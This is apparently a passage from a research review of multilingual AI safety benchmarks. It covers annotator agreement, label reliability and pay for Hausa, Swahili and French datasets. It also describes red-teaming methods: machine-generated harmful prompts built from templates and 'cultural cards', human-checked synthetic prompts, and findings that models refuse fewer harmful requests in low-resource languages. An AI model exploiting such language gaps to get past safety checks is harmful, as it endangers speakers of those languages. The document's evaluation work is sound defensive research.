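Developers' reports list fewer languages than the academic benchmarks do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes tests with harmful and harmless requests on 16 subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The list includes neither Hausa nor Swahili, and Hindi is its only Indian language. The card also reports capability results on MILU, a test of knowledge in several Indian languages.

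Anthropic combines the results for all seven languages. Without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7 per cent of single harmful requests. If each language had the same number of prompts, that average could mean 97 per cent in six languages and only 81 per cent in the seventh. Combining the languages hides much less for harmless requests, because Fable 5.1 refused 0 per cent of them overall and so can't have refused many in any one language.

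The description of these tests does not specify whether speakers wrote the prompts in each language or someone translated them. For tests of longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's personality, aims and tactics. An earlier Claude model plays that user, and Anthropic checks whether the new model behaves appropriately throughout. One set of these tests, on covert influence campaigns, uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The description does not name the languages used in the longer conversations. The audit found no native-authored Hausa or Swahili data in this format.

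OpenAI has used a more indirect test for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a policy the developer supplies. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the company tested the model in 14 languages with a professionally translated general-knowledge exam. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not directly measure how well the model classifies content. A model could answer chemistry questions in a language and still fail to recognise insults in that language.

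OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a chatbot model from September 2026, on challenging requests from real use and from human red-teaming. Real requests have the advantage of being in users' own words. But unless the company deliberately adds requests in less common languages, a sample of real requests will be mostly in the languages its customers use most.

### Does money explain the gaps?

In the audit, dependence on translated or synthetic data increases from French to Swahili to Hausa, and problems with access get worse in the same order. This part of the audit fits what we would expect if money alone determined coverage, in which case French would have the best data on every harm, followed by Swahili and then Hausa.

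Misinformation is an exception to this pattern, because Swahili has native-authored data on it while the audit found only translated data in French. Researchers created the Swahili data in response to an election. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that coverage also depends on the priorities of the people who work on a language. The evidence is fairly thin, because the audit was not exhaustive and a single native-authored French dataset that it missed would remove the exception, though it is clear how one project filled a gap in Swahili.

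Work on local priorities also needs funding. AfriHate had a grant from the Lacuna Fund, and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, paid its professional translators $19 to $54 an hour. Mustafa and Wu link two of the strongest benchmarks on language mixing to government investment in Singapore, where people commonly combine English with Malay, Chinese and Tamil. The team or its funder still has to choose which harms to study. Hate speech and false claims during an election attract public attention, while self-harm may be less visible to people who award grants.

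The missing prompts would not cost much to write. The Albanian dataset has 395 prompts on self-harm and 200 on sexual content. At 15 minutes per prompt, writing the same number in Hausa would take about 149 hours. Wages would come to about $1,100 at $7.50 an hour, or $2,700 at $18, not including the cost of finding and supporting the writers.

### Does protecting annotators explain them?

Research teams may have avoided self-harm and sexual content to protect their annotators, but this is only a hypothesis. Onuoha and colleagues give annotators' welfare as a reason for missing agreement figures, but they say data on these two harms is lacking because the field gives them low priority.

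The hypothesis is plausible because counselling is scarce in many of the countries concerned, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse a suicide project that offered annotators no support. But Hausa and Swahili annotators have read thousands of hateful posts, which can also cause distress. An explanation based on annotators' welfare would have to account for why teams accepted this risk and refused the other.

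The Albanian dataset shows that a team working in a less-resourced language can cover self-harm and child exploitation if it decides to. Albanian has about 7.5 million speakers and very little language technology, yet self-harm is the largest of the dataset's 11 categories, and another 230 prompts cover child exploitation. Zaghouani and colleagues had all 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian. Writing the self-harm prompts often meant imagining what a young or vulnerable person would ask. The prompts average about nine words and use only the standard language, so they probably miss much of the slang people use to discuss these subjects. The dataset is available only on request.

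The type of project may better explain the gap. Most native-authored data in Hausa and Swahili consists of tweets that researchers collected to detect hate speech, abuse or political misinformation, and the labels don't include self-harm. Aya Red-teaming and the Albanian dataset consist of prompts for testing chatbots and were built from broader lists of harms. If this is right, the gap partly reflects when the work began, and native-authored prompts on self-harm may appear as more African teams turn from social media to chatbots. Researchers could find out whether concern for annotators also played a part by asking the teams behind the existing datasets why they left these subjects out.

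## How reliable are the labels in less-resourced languages?

Even where a language has data on a harm, another speaker might reject many of the labels. Researchers usually check this by measuring agreement between annotators, but Onuoha and colleagues found an agreement figure for only six of the 25 slices in their audit. One of the six is for labels of mood in Hausa tweets, not harm. The other five figures range from 0.13 to 0.75.

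*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the five, for Hausa and Swahili tweets that native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) reports a third, for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of social media posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The fourth is for political tweets in Swahili, and the fifth is for the French part of PolyGuard, a large dataset for training guard models.

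| Labels | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AfriHate, Hausa | Free-marginal kappa | 0.75 |
| AfriHate, Swahili | Free-marginal kappa | 0.55 |
| Political tweets, Swahili | Kappa | 0.435, rising to 0.552 in a later round |
| PolyGuard, French | Krippendorff's alpha | about 0.47 |
| XTREMESPEECH, Kenya | Cohen's kappa | 0.13 |

Much of the apparent variation in label reliability comes from the formulas used to measure it and the choice of posts. The Hausa labels look far more reliable than the Kenyan ones, and the French labels look worse than AfriHate's Swahili ones.

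### Different formulas for chance

These statistics define chance agreement differently. Cohen's kappa bases it on each annotator's own labelling habits, while free-marginal kappa assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often. With three labels, chance agreement is therefore always one third:

free-marginal κ = (observed agreement − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

AfriHate's figures imply that two annotators gave the same label to about 83 per cent of Hausa tweets and about 70 per cent of Swahili tweets. If at least two of the three annotators agreed on every tweet, all three agreed on about 75 per cent of the Hausa tweets and 55 per cent of the Swahili ones.

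The two Kenyan annotators gave the same severity label to 58 per cent of posts. Measured by free-marginal kappa, their agreement would be 0.37 instead of 0.13, which closes more than half of the gap with AfriHate's Swahili labels. The next table applies the same calculation to all four countries in XTREMESPEECH, and its last column shows agreement on which group a post targets.

| Country | Same severity label | Cohen's kappa, severity | Free-marginal kappa, severity | Cohen's kappa, target group |
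|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| India | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Kenya | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The Brazilian labels have the lowest Cohen's kappa of the four but the highest free-marginal kappa. More than 90 per cent of the Brazilian posts carry the mildest label, "derogatory", so the annotators could agree on most posts while disagreeing about nearly all the severe ones. When one annotator labelled a post "dangerous", another agreed only 6 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore the more useful figure for a developer who wants to catch dangerous posts.

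The choice of posts also affects reliability. XTREMESPEECH leaves out neutral posts, so its annotators judged only how bad each post was and never had the easy task of telling an insult from a neutral remark.

The Kenyan figure is also weak evidence about Swahili. Only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan posts are entirely in Swahili, while 2,695 are in English and the rest mix the two.

### The people who labelled AfriHate and XTREMESPEECH

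Muhammad and colleagues could not rely on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific for African languages, so they recruited native speakers and trained them. Three people labelled the Hausa tweets and five labelled the Swahili ones. A native speaker led each language team and checked the quality of the labels. The annotators had detailed guidelines, earned more than the minimum wage and could quit at any time.

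Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high agreement in Hausa to a filtering step. In a pilot, most Hausa tweets were neutral because some of the search terms are insults only in certain regions. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Annotators therefore first picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a separate pool. Swahili had no such step, and the researchers do not explain its lower agreement.

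The other languages support this account. Kappa averages 0.73 across the eight AfriHate languages with filtering and 0.58 across the seven without it. However, seven of the eight filtered languages also had only three annotators, and a small team may find it easier to agree on an interpretation. The eighth, Igbo, had six annotators and still reached 0.80.

For XTREMESPEECH, anthropologists interviewed independent fact-checkers about their knowledge of local communities and chose 13, including two men in Kenya. The fact-checkers helped design the labels, discussed example cases with the researchers and searched for posts to label. The project paid them €1.50 per post, and €1 per post in a later relabelling task. At five minutes per post, €1.50 comes to €18 an hour, although some of the money may have gone to the organisations that employed the fact-checkers.

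To measure agreement, each Kenyan fact-checker labelled 1,250 posts that the other had found. The remaining Kenyan posts, about half of the total, have only one label. When the first person had chosen one of the two labels that call for removing a post, the second also chose one of those two only 43 per cent of the time. A filter trained to remove these posts would learn from decisions that another fact-checker often would not have made.

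Maronikolakis and colleagues blame the low agreement on the lack of neutral posts and the uneven numbers of posts per label. They also point out that low agreement is common in this field. An earlier hate speech dataset in German, a well-resourced language, had an alpha between 0.18 and 0.29.

### Were the annotators careless or overworked?

In XTREMESPEECH, the Indian annotators agreed much more on which group a post targeted (kappa 0.81) than on how severe it was (kappa 0.11), even though the same people read the same posts for both. The Kenyan gap is smaller but in the same direction. Carelessness is a poor explanation for these results, because someone who clicked without reading would get the target group wrong as well as the severity.

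AfriHate allows a rough test of overwork, because its languages had very different numbers of tweets and annotators. This table shows the two heaviest workloads, the two highest and two lowest agreement figures, and Hausa, assuming that each team shared the work equally:

| Language | Annotators | Tweets per annotator | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 5 | 12,700 | 0.55 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 10,600 | 0.65 |
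| Hausa | 3 | 6,600 | 0.75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 4,700 | 0.81 |
| Zulu | 3 | 4,300 | 0.81 |
| Somali | 7 | 2,700 | 0.46 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 2,500 | 0.46 |

In the first five rows, agreement rises as the workload falls, as it would if tired annotators made more mistakes. But the Somali and Tigrinya teams had much less to read and agreed least. Fatigue may still have contributed to the disagreement in Swahili, since the total number of tweets does not show how fast people worked or how long their shifts were.

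The majority labels in Swahili seem to follow a consistent pattern, despite the lower agreement between individual annotators. A model trained on AfriHate scored about 91 out of 100 on new Swahili tweets, its best result in any of the 15 languages, compared with 82 in Hausa. (The score, called F1, balances missed cases against false alarms.) If many of the Swahili labels were random mistakes, the model would have struggled to predict them. Part of the reason for the high score may be that Swahili had three times as many training tweets, many of them from older collections whose topics could reveal the label. However, GPT-4o, which saw only 20 examples, also did best in Swahili, with 85 compared with 58 in Hausa. Neither result rules out labels that are consistently biased.

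### Do the categories fit local usage?

Onuoha and colleagues treat low agreement as evidence about the labels rather than the annotators. They argue that agreement is highest where a language community designed its own categories, and lowest where annotators apply a scale made for comparing countries to one country's politics.

In the XTREMESPEECH dataset, the label "exclusionary" covers posts that call for or imply excluding a vulnerable group. When one German fact-checker had chosen it, another agreed 62 per cent of the time. In Kenya the figure was 12 per cent, so the two Kenyan fact-checkers evidently did not share an understanding of the term.

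The argument is otherwise less convincing. Fact-checkers from all four countries helped design the XTREMESPEECH labels, so researchers did not simply impose them. AfriHate's figures are higher partly because of its filtering and its use of a formula that gives higher results.

The written definitions may be a bigger problem than their origin. A post counts as "dangerous" only if it meets five conditions, including that it calls for harm, that the speaker has a lot of influence over the audience, and that the target group is historically disadvantaged. The fact-checker who found a post could see who had written it, but the second annotator saw only the text and so often couldn't judge the speaker's influence. If a popular local politician posted a call to drive a group out of town, the first annotator might recognise the author, while the second could easily assume the post came from someone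 with no following.

Asking raters more precise questions can remove some of this confusion. Parrish and colleagues have raters judge separately whether a chatbot's answer is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate. Giving someone a clock is harmless, but it is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like one for attending a funeral. With only one label for both questions, raters who all knew about the taboo could still disagree about an answer that recommends a clock as a gift.

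### Do speakers really disagree?

Rewording would not resolve some disagreements. The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two ethnic groups that held political power at the time, were ethnic minorities. One counted them as minorities because politics often set them against everyone else. The other pointed out that they were among the largest groups in the country and well represented in government.

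This political disagreement also affected the severity labels. A call for violence against the Kikuyu can count as "dangerous" under the definition only if the Kikuyu are a disadvantaged group. After discussions with the fact-checkers, the team created a new category, "large ethnic groups", and had all the affected posts relabelled. The new category contained 2,273 posts, more than any other target group in the Kenyan data.

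In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had three people in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria label 3,200 YouTube comments from their own country. The annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it treated gender negatively, positively or neutrally. All three groups used the same guidelines, but Krippendorff's alpha for the final label was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria.

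Annotators reached no majority on how gender was treated in 306 of the 1,623 Nigerian comments that most of them considered gender-related, compared with 14 comments in India and 42 in Kenya. Examples include "man must hustle" and the Igbo *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"), which can be a plain description, a compliment or a stereotype. Koch and colleagues attribute such splits to real ambiguity about social norms, not just to mistakes.

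That plausibly explains these examples, but it can't be the whole explanation. Alpha among the Nigerian annotators was also only 0.54 on the simpler question of whether a comment mentioned gender, compared with about 0.8 in the other two countries. The Nigerian comments include Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo as well as English, and few people read all of these well, so some of the disagreement may come from annotators who did not fully understand the comment. A larger team could have sent each comment to people who knew the language.

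The Kenyan results also show that agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. Alpha was 0.72 for the YouTube comments and 0.21 for the severity labels in XTREMESPEECH, although both datasets come from Kenya and mix English with Swahili.

A project could show annotators some posts twice to distinguish differences of judgement from carelessness. If two annotators each give the same answers both times but keep disagreeing with each other, they probably hold different views.

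### Who gets hired

High agreement can hide bias if the annotators resemble one another. Suppose that 70 per cent of a language's speakers find a certain word hateful, but only 10 per cent of the students at its best university do. Two randomly chosen students would agree about the word 82 per cent of the time, while two randomly chosen speakers would agree only 58 per cent of the time. A panel of three students would label the word harmless by majority vote about 97 per cent of the time, and their higher agreement would make the dataset look more reliable than one that reflected the whole community.

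For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a Southeast Asian safety dataset, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) hired 50 undergraduates and master's students at a top university in the region, all of whom had passed an English test for admission. They included 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers. Applicants had to pass a ten-item trial and were paid for it even if they failed. The pay was $18 an hour, more than twice Outlier's advertised maximum in Indonesia.

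These are good working conditions, and the students agreed strongly about which prompts and answers were safe or harmful. They agreed much less about a third label, "sensitive", for material that might upset some people without harming anyone. For instance, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe or unsafe.

Agreement on "sensitive" is low partly because the team also used that label whenever no majority emerged. About half of the prompts in this part of the benchmark received it. Most guard models use only the labels "safe" and "harmful", so for its main tests the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. This rule therefore determined which label counted as correct for a large part of the test.

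Students who speak good English are convenient for a project that works in both languages. But they are probably younger, better educated and more urban than most speakers of Burmese or Tamil, and may not know insults that are common among farmers or older people.

Other projects draw their annotators from different but equally narrow groups. Koch and colleagues found their nine annotators through professional networks. Parrish and colleagues got raters from vendors or research teams, depending on the country, and three people judged each answer in the human-checked sample. Both Kenyan fact-checkers in XTREMESPEECH were men, although 396 of the Kenyan posts target women.

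Very small panels also make it hard to tell how often other annotators would agree. The 2,500 posts that both Kenyan fact-checkers labelled are enough to measure precisely how often these two people agree, but they are weak evidence of how often two other Kenyans would. Solving this problem requires more annotators, however many posts these two label.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) say they generated training data with language models partly because native annotators are scarce. They recruited 32 people who had grown up in the countries concerned, but only to check 100 examples each.

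### What dataset builders report

The survey of dataset builders by Ousidhoum and colleagues suggests that poor labels are a common complaint but not the main one. Many respondents had chosen a language because its existing resources were inadequate. When asked what was wrong with these resources, 78 per cent named a lack of data, 58 per cent unrepresentative data and 25 per cent poor annotations. Respondents also criticised datasets that rely on machine translation or only on the standard form of a language.

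Several people described pressure to work without pay. Some junior researchers were told that joining a community project was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Others were told that helping speakers of their language should be reward enough. These appeals came from both small groups and large technology companies. In some cases, better-known researchers were listed as first authors on papers they had contributed little to.

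Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend that companies and laboratories pay annotators under binding contracts, and that papers include evidence of fair treatment. Teams should agree on authorship before the work starts. Annotators should be able to become co-authors by doing more of the research, such as choosing representative examples or analysing a model's errors in their language. They are well placed to do this because they know which posts were hard to label and why.

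The survey has a clear selection problem, which its authors acknowledge. They recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists and online research communities, where people with strong views may be more likely to reply. Two of the three authors also worked on AfriHate, so they know these difficulties first-hand.

### What labour conditions can explain

None of these projects varied pay, hours or training while keeping the language and task the same, so their agreement figures cannot show whether better-treated annotators would produce more reliable labels. Decent pay does not guarantee agreement, since the students paid $18 an hour still disagreed about sensitive material, and the fact-checkers, whose rate per post was fairly generous, had the lowest agreement in the audit.

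The available comparisons vary factors other than pay and workload. In XTREMESPEECH, kappa in India went from 0.11 to 0.81 when the question changed but the annotators and their pay stayed the same. In GENDIS, which kept the same question and recruitment method, alpha went from 0.47 in one country to 0.77 in another. With differences this large, a modest effect of pay or workload would be very hard to detect by comparing datasets.

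Money and recruitment more obviously affect how many people label each post and how varied those people are. A team that can afford only two annotators, or can reach only its own students and contacts, will struggle to distinguish a mistake from a minority view. Larger budgets also pay for repeated rounds of labelling. In the Swahili political dataset, agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.435 to 0.552 between rounds. Practice or clearer guidelines may have improved the labels, or the annotators may just have learned to answer alike. The team could test this by giving the same posts to a new group of Swahili speakers and checking whether they agree more with the later labels than with the earlier ones.

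## Can translation and synthetic data replace native annotators?

Larger and more varied groups of annotators cost more in every language, and each new language requires recruiting and training more people. Once a team has connected language models and translation tools, however, adding Hausa or Quechua takes little more than computing time. Machine-made data also spares people from writing hateful or dangerous requests, and from reading them if nobody checks the output.

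The possible savings are very large. Neuwinger and colleagues used language models to produce about 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, four-fifths of them for training and the rest for testing. At 15 minutes per prompt, people would need about 460,000 hours to write that many, which would cost nearly $3.5 million at $7.50 an hour. This comparison overstates the savings, however, because all the prompts derive from 2,500 English ones, and nobody would pay people to write more than 700 variations on each.

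### The template method

Neuwinger and colleagues accept that people produce the best red-teaming prompts, but they argue that human red-teaming rarely covers less-resourced languages at scale, and that recruiting native speakers takes too long when companies release new models so often. Machine translation alone is no substitute, because it leaves out local context.

The method, published in October 2026, separates a prompt's harmful words from the rest of the sentence. A model might turn "Write a sign telling ladder-borrowers to keep out of my shop" into "Write a sign telling [group] to keep out of my shop". It then translates the template, and a second model checks the translation. The first model fills the gap with a general harmful term, something harmless such as "dogs", or a name from the local culture. The second model accepts or rejects each finished prompt.

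The local names come from "cultural cards", which list groups, organisations, events and sensitive subjects for each language. One Google model wrote the cards and another checked them. The researchers reviewed cards only for a few languages they knew. If "ladder-borrower" was missing from the models' training data, the card would leave it out and no prompt would contain it. Only about 5 per cent of the 1.84 million prompts contain local names, partly because the names did not fit most templates.

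Most of the leading models complied with these prompts less often than with the translated versions, but the prompts revealed failures that translation missed. When the researchers kept the rest of the wording the same, fewer than half of the failures occurred with both kinds of prompt.

Training on the new data made smaller models much safer on a separate test set covering 60 languages:

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before and after | Refused harmless requests, before and after | School mathematics score, before and after |
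|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 6.3% | 63.3%, 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 19.8% | 83.0%, 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 5.3% | 84.0%, 68.5% |

The improvement was nearly as large in languages that were not in the training data. However, the same method produced both the training and the test prompts, so the models may partly have learned the style of those prompts. Harmful answers also became rarer on Aya Red-teaming, which uses prompts written by people, but all three models had started with a harmful-answer rate of about 2 per cent or less.

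People checked only a tiny part of the data. Safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently made 600 judgements across 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones, often because a request that was softened or framed as fiction still seemed harmful.

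A model that sensibly refuses such a request will appear overcautious in a test, and training a model to answer it may teach the model to help with things that speakers consider harmful. With only one or two raters per language, the check also can't show whether the method worked badly in a particular language.

### AfriGuard's human checks

AfriGuard, the African dataset by Azime and colleagues, also consists of text that a model wrote, but native speakers checked every stage, from the English scenarios to the translated prompts. Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios for each of the ten languages. The team chose Grok 3 because other models lacked recent knowledge of the countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers per language labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe and assigned it to one of ten categories of harm. A coordinator also voted on the category.

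In nine of the languages, at least 98.8 per cent of the ratings for plausibility and authenticity were good, meaning 3 or higher out of 5. For Wolof, the only language in the set from a mainly French-speaking context, about 85 per cent were good. When annotators disagreed, the team discussed the scenario with them and looked for news reports or Facebook posts about similar events. This is a reasonable way to establish that something has happened, but a documented event can still be an odd choice for a test if most speakers have never heard of it.

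The project employed 30 annotators, ten coordinators, three people who oversaw the annotation and two administrative assistants. It recruited annotators and coordinators through an African AI community and preferred people with experience in linguistics, annotation or translation. They had contracts, training and access to support. Azime and colleagues thank the annotators by name and write that pay exceeded the average daily wage in each country and followed "international wage standards", but they give no amounts. Without an hourly rate, readers cannot compare this pay with Outlier's or tell whether it was good for a trained linguist.

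The team used generated prompts partly to reduce annotators' exposure to harmful material. Annotators did not have to invent dangerous requests, the part of red-teaming that most worries Pendse and colleagues. But each annotator still had to read around 1,000 unsafe prompts, about half of the 2,000 in each language, and may have read many of them again when checking the translations.

### Does rechecking improve the labels?

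When agreement in a language was low, Azime and colleagues told the annotators and asked them to review their labels carefully, without saying which prompts were in dispute. After this review, all three annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 98.8 per cent of prompts on average. Kappa was very high, at 0.985 for these labels and 0.977 for the ten categories. By comparison, kappa for AfriHate's Hausa labels was 0.75.

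The instruction sensibly didn't tell annotators which prompts were in dispute, so they couldn't simply switch to the majority's answer, and a second reading may well have corrected real slips. But they could still have guessed which labels their colleagues would choose, or discussed difficult prompts with them. If an annotator from Marram was the only one to mark a prompt about ladder-borrowers as unsafe and then changed the label to match the others, agreement would rise but the label would get worse.

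The published scores date from after the review, so readers can't tell how many labels changed. If the team kept the original labels, it could ask new native speakers to judge the prompts whose labels changed, without showing them either label. If these speakers mostly chose the revised label, the review improved the data.

Much of the agreement probably comes from the prompts. Grok 3 was instructed to produce only "benign" prompts and "highly dangerous or illegal" ones, and most people would agree about such extremes. A dataset like this is useful for teaching a model the basic distinction, but it leaves out the debatable cases where a native speaker's judgement is most valuable.

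The near-perfect agreement on categories is harder to explain, because many prompts could fit more than one. Even the best AI models scored below 60 out of 100 on this task. Perhaps the annotators shared local knowledge that the models lacked, or had settled on conventions for overlapping categories.

### The same process, unequal translations

Giving every language the same treatment does not guarantee the same quality. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guard models can apply written safety rules in African languages. For an earlier Google-led project, 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts had written 8,091 difficult questions in seven languages, and *UbuntuGuard* used only English questions from that set. GPT-5 turned each question into a set of five to eight rules, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules,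 and Google Translate put everything into the African languages.

A GPT-based tool then scored the translations out of 100. To choose a passing score, the team recruited four volunteers, one native speaker each of Hausa, Swahili, Igbo and Yoruba. Each volunteer checked 20 pairs, each containing a set of rules and a conversation. The researchers compared these judgements with the automatic scores, set the threshold at 70 and applied it to every language, including those without a volunteer.

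| Language | Average score, conversations | Average score, rules | Test pairs before filtering | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 96.99 | 93.30 | 435 | 435 |
| Ewe | 96.93 | 95.33 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | 97.92 | 94.70 | 313 | 313 |
| Hausa | 93.31 | 66.37 | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 92.37 | 54.32 | 317 | 144 |
| Igbo | 92.36 | 42.62 | 388 | 98 |

The Hausa conversations scored well, but the rules fell below the threshold. Onuoha and colleagues regard this as their clearest evidence of unequal quality, because the software, the checks and the threshold were the same for Hausa and Swahili. They also criticise Abdullahi and colleagues for releasing Hausa material below their own standard. This criticism is only partly fair, because the team removed from the test set every pair in which either part fell below the threshold, including 190 in Hausa.

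The training data are a bigger concern. The team did not score them because running the automatic tool was expensive. If they contain the same share of poor translations as the test data, about 670 of the 1,656 Hausa training pairs and nearly 1,400 of the 1,854 Igbo pairs would fail.

High automatic scores also need some caution. A web archive cited by Azime and colleagues has ten times as much text in Igbo as in Twi, the main variety of Akan, yet the Akan rules scored more than twice as high as the Igbo ones. Google may translate such documents better into Akan. But the scoring tool may also miss errors in languages it handles poorly, and no native speaker checked the Akan or Ewe translations. When guard models judged the high-scoring Ewe conversations against English rules, they were wrong 41 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for Swahili. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute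 this to the models' limited proficiency in Ewe, a weakness the scoring tool could share.

They say human checking was limited by a shortage of expert native speakers. For a language as widely spoken as Hausa, money and organisation seem more likely obstacles. If each pair takes ten minutes to check, one speaker could review all 468 Hausa test pairs in 78 hours, for $585 at $7.50 an hour or about $1,400 at $18.

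### Is more data what models need?

Better translations would help less than expected if models already recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that this often happens. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

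To find out why, the researchers looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which they could score any prompt:

harmfulness score = activation · direction

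Suppose harmful English prompts score 10 on average and harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. In Yoruba the averages might be 5 and 1. The model's activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but most harmful ones score too low to be refused. In the actual results, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time in most languages, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

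If a model already has an internal signal for harmfulness, a few examples may be enough to make use of it. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each low-resource language to set a threshold for this signal, then strengthened the signal whenever a prompt exceeded the threshold. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Speakers could write 64 prompts in about 16 hours, for less than $300 at $18 an hour. However, the adjusted models failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests.

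*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the same difference in English, and calculates how much of the English signal remains:

share retained = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The share was below 10 per cent for most combinations of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27 per cent.

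The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Aziz and colleagues measured how reliably harmful and harmless prompts can be told apart, while the other study measured the size of the difference between them. A small difference can still be enough to tell them apart reliably. In the invented example, the English averages are 8 points apart. Suppose the averages in another language are a tenth as far apart, at 0.8 points. If individual prompts typically differ from their average by only 0.3 points, a harmful prompt will still outscore a harmless one about 97 per cent of the time.

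This does not reconcile all the results. For Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen2.5, the retained share was slightly negative, meaning that harmful prompts pointed away from the English signal. Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal in both languages in models from the same families. They combined ten languages to find their direction, chose a different layer for each model and used different prompts, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Both papers suggest that models can detect harmful requests without responding accordingly. However, the evidence in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* is correlational, and neither study tested models with more than nine billion parameters.

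Onuoha and colleagues report that recent models have closed some older language weaknesses but not others. More data could still be necessary for harms that a model misinterprets. Adjusting a threshold will not help with "ladder-borrower" if the model interprets it as someone who borrows ladders. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, which includes harms specific to Indonesia. The best classifier was about 90 per cent accurate with one model and 71 per cent with another, which is some evidence that existing knowledge of local harms is largely sufficient in some models but not in all.

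The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that safety systems rely too much on a message's words and too little on what the message does. They note that classifiers can label African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English, even though no language has more training data than English. They also tested five systems in 11 languages on harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers.

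This could be a problem for the template method, because its harmful and harmless prompts share a sentence and differ mainly in the words that fill the gap. A model could learn to refuse certain words. AfriGuard's pairs keep the setting the same and change the user's intention, which is closer to what Sabadin and colleagues want. Sabadin and colleagues have not yet shown that training on what messages do would produce a better system, because suitable test sets do not exist.

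### The work left for people

Machines can already write large numbers of prompts, vary them and produce a first translation. People still have to supply insults and situations that the models fail to generate, judge debatable cases, and check translations in languages where automatic scores are unreliable. If one model writes the data and a similar model checks it, both may miss the same mistake.

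These jobs take fewer hours than writing everything by hand. The estimate below, for 2,000 prompts in one language, assumes 15 minutes to write a prompt, one minute for each judgement by each of three annotators, and two minutes to check a translation. It leaves out the answers, supervision and recruitment.

| Task | People write the prompts | A model writes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 500 scenarios | – | 25 hours |
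| Writing prompts | 500 hours | – |
| Labelling prompts safe or unsafe | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Choosing categories | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Checking translations | – | 67 hours |
| Total | 700 hours | 292 hours |
| Wages at $7.50 an hour | $5,250 | $2,190 |

Using a model cuts the hours needed for each language by more than half, but total work need not fall. A developer with a fixed wage budget could cover 24 languages instead of ten. More people would get work, but each would work fewer hours, and unpaid training would take up a larger share of their time. The new jobs are also open to fewer people. AfriGuard's annotators had to judge scenarios and prompts in English before checking the translations, which rules out speakers who know only their own language.

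None of these studies measured whether the remaining work pays better, and the other evidence is not encouraging. Welo Data's rate for checking Swahili translations was less than half of RWS's rate for collecting and labelling Swahili data. The four people who checked translations for Abdullahi and colleagues were volunteers. AfriGuard is a more encouraging example because its pay was above the average wage, although the amount is unknown. Each hour of checking now affects more data, but vendors have little reason to raise rates because annotators' other job options have not improved.

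The savings would still cover a substantial raise. A team that spent the full $5,250 on the remaining 292 hours could pay its annotators about $18 an hour instead of $7.50.

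## What could improve the conditions, and would the data improve too?

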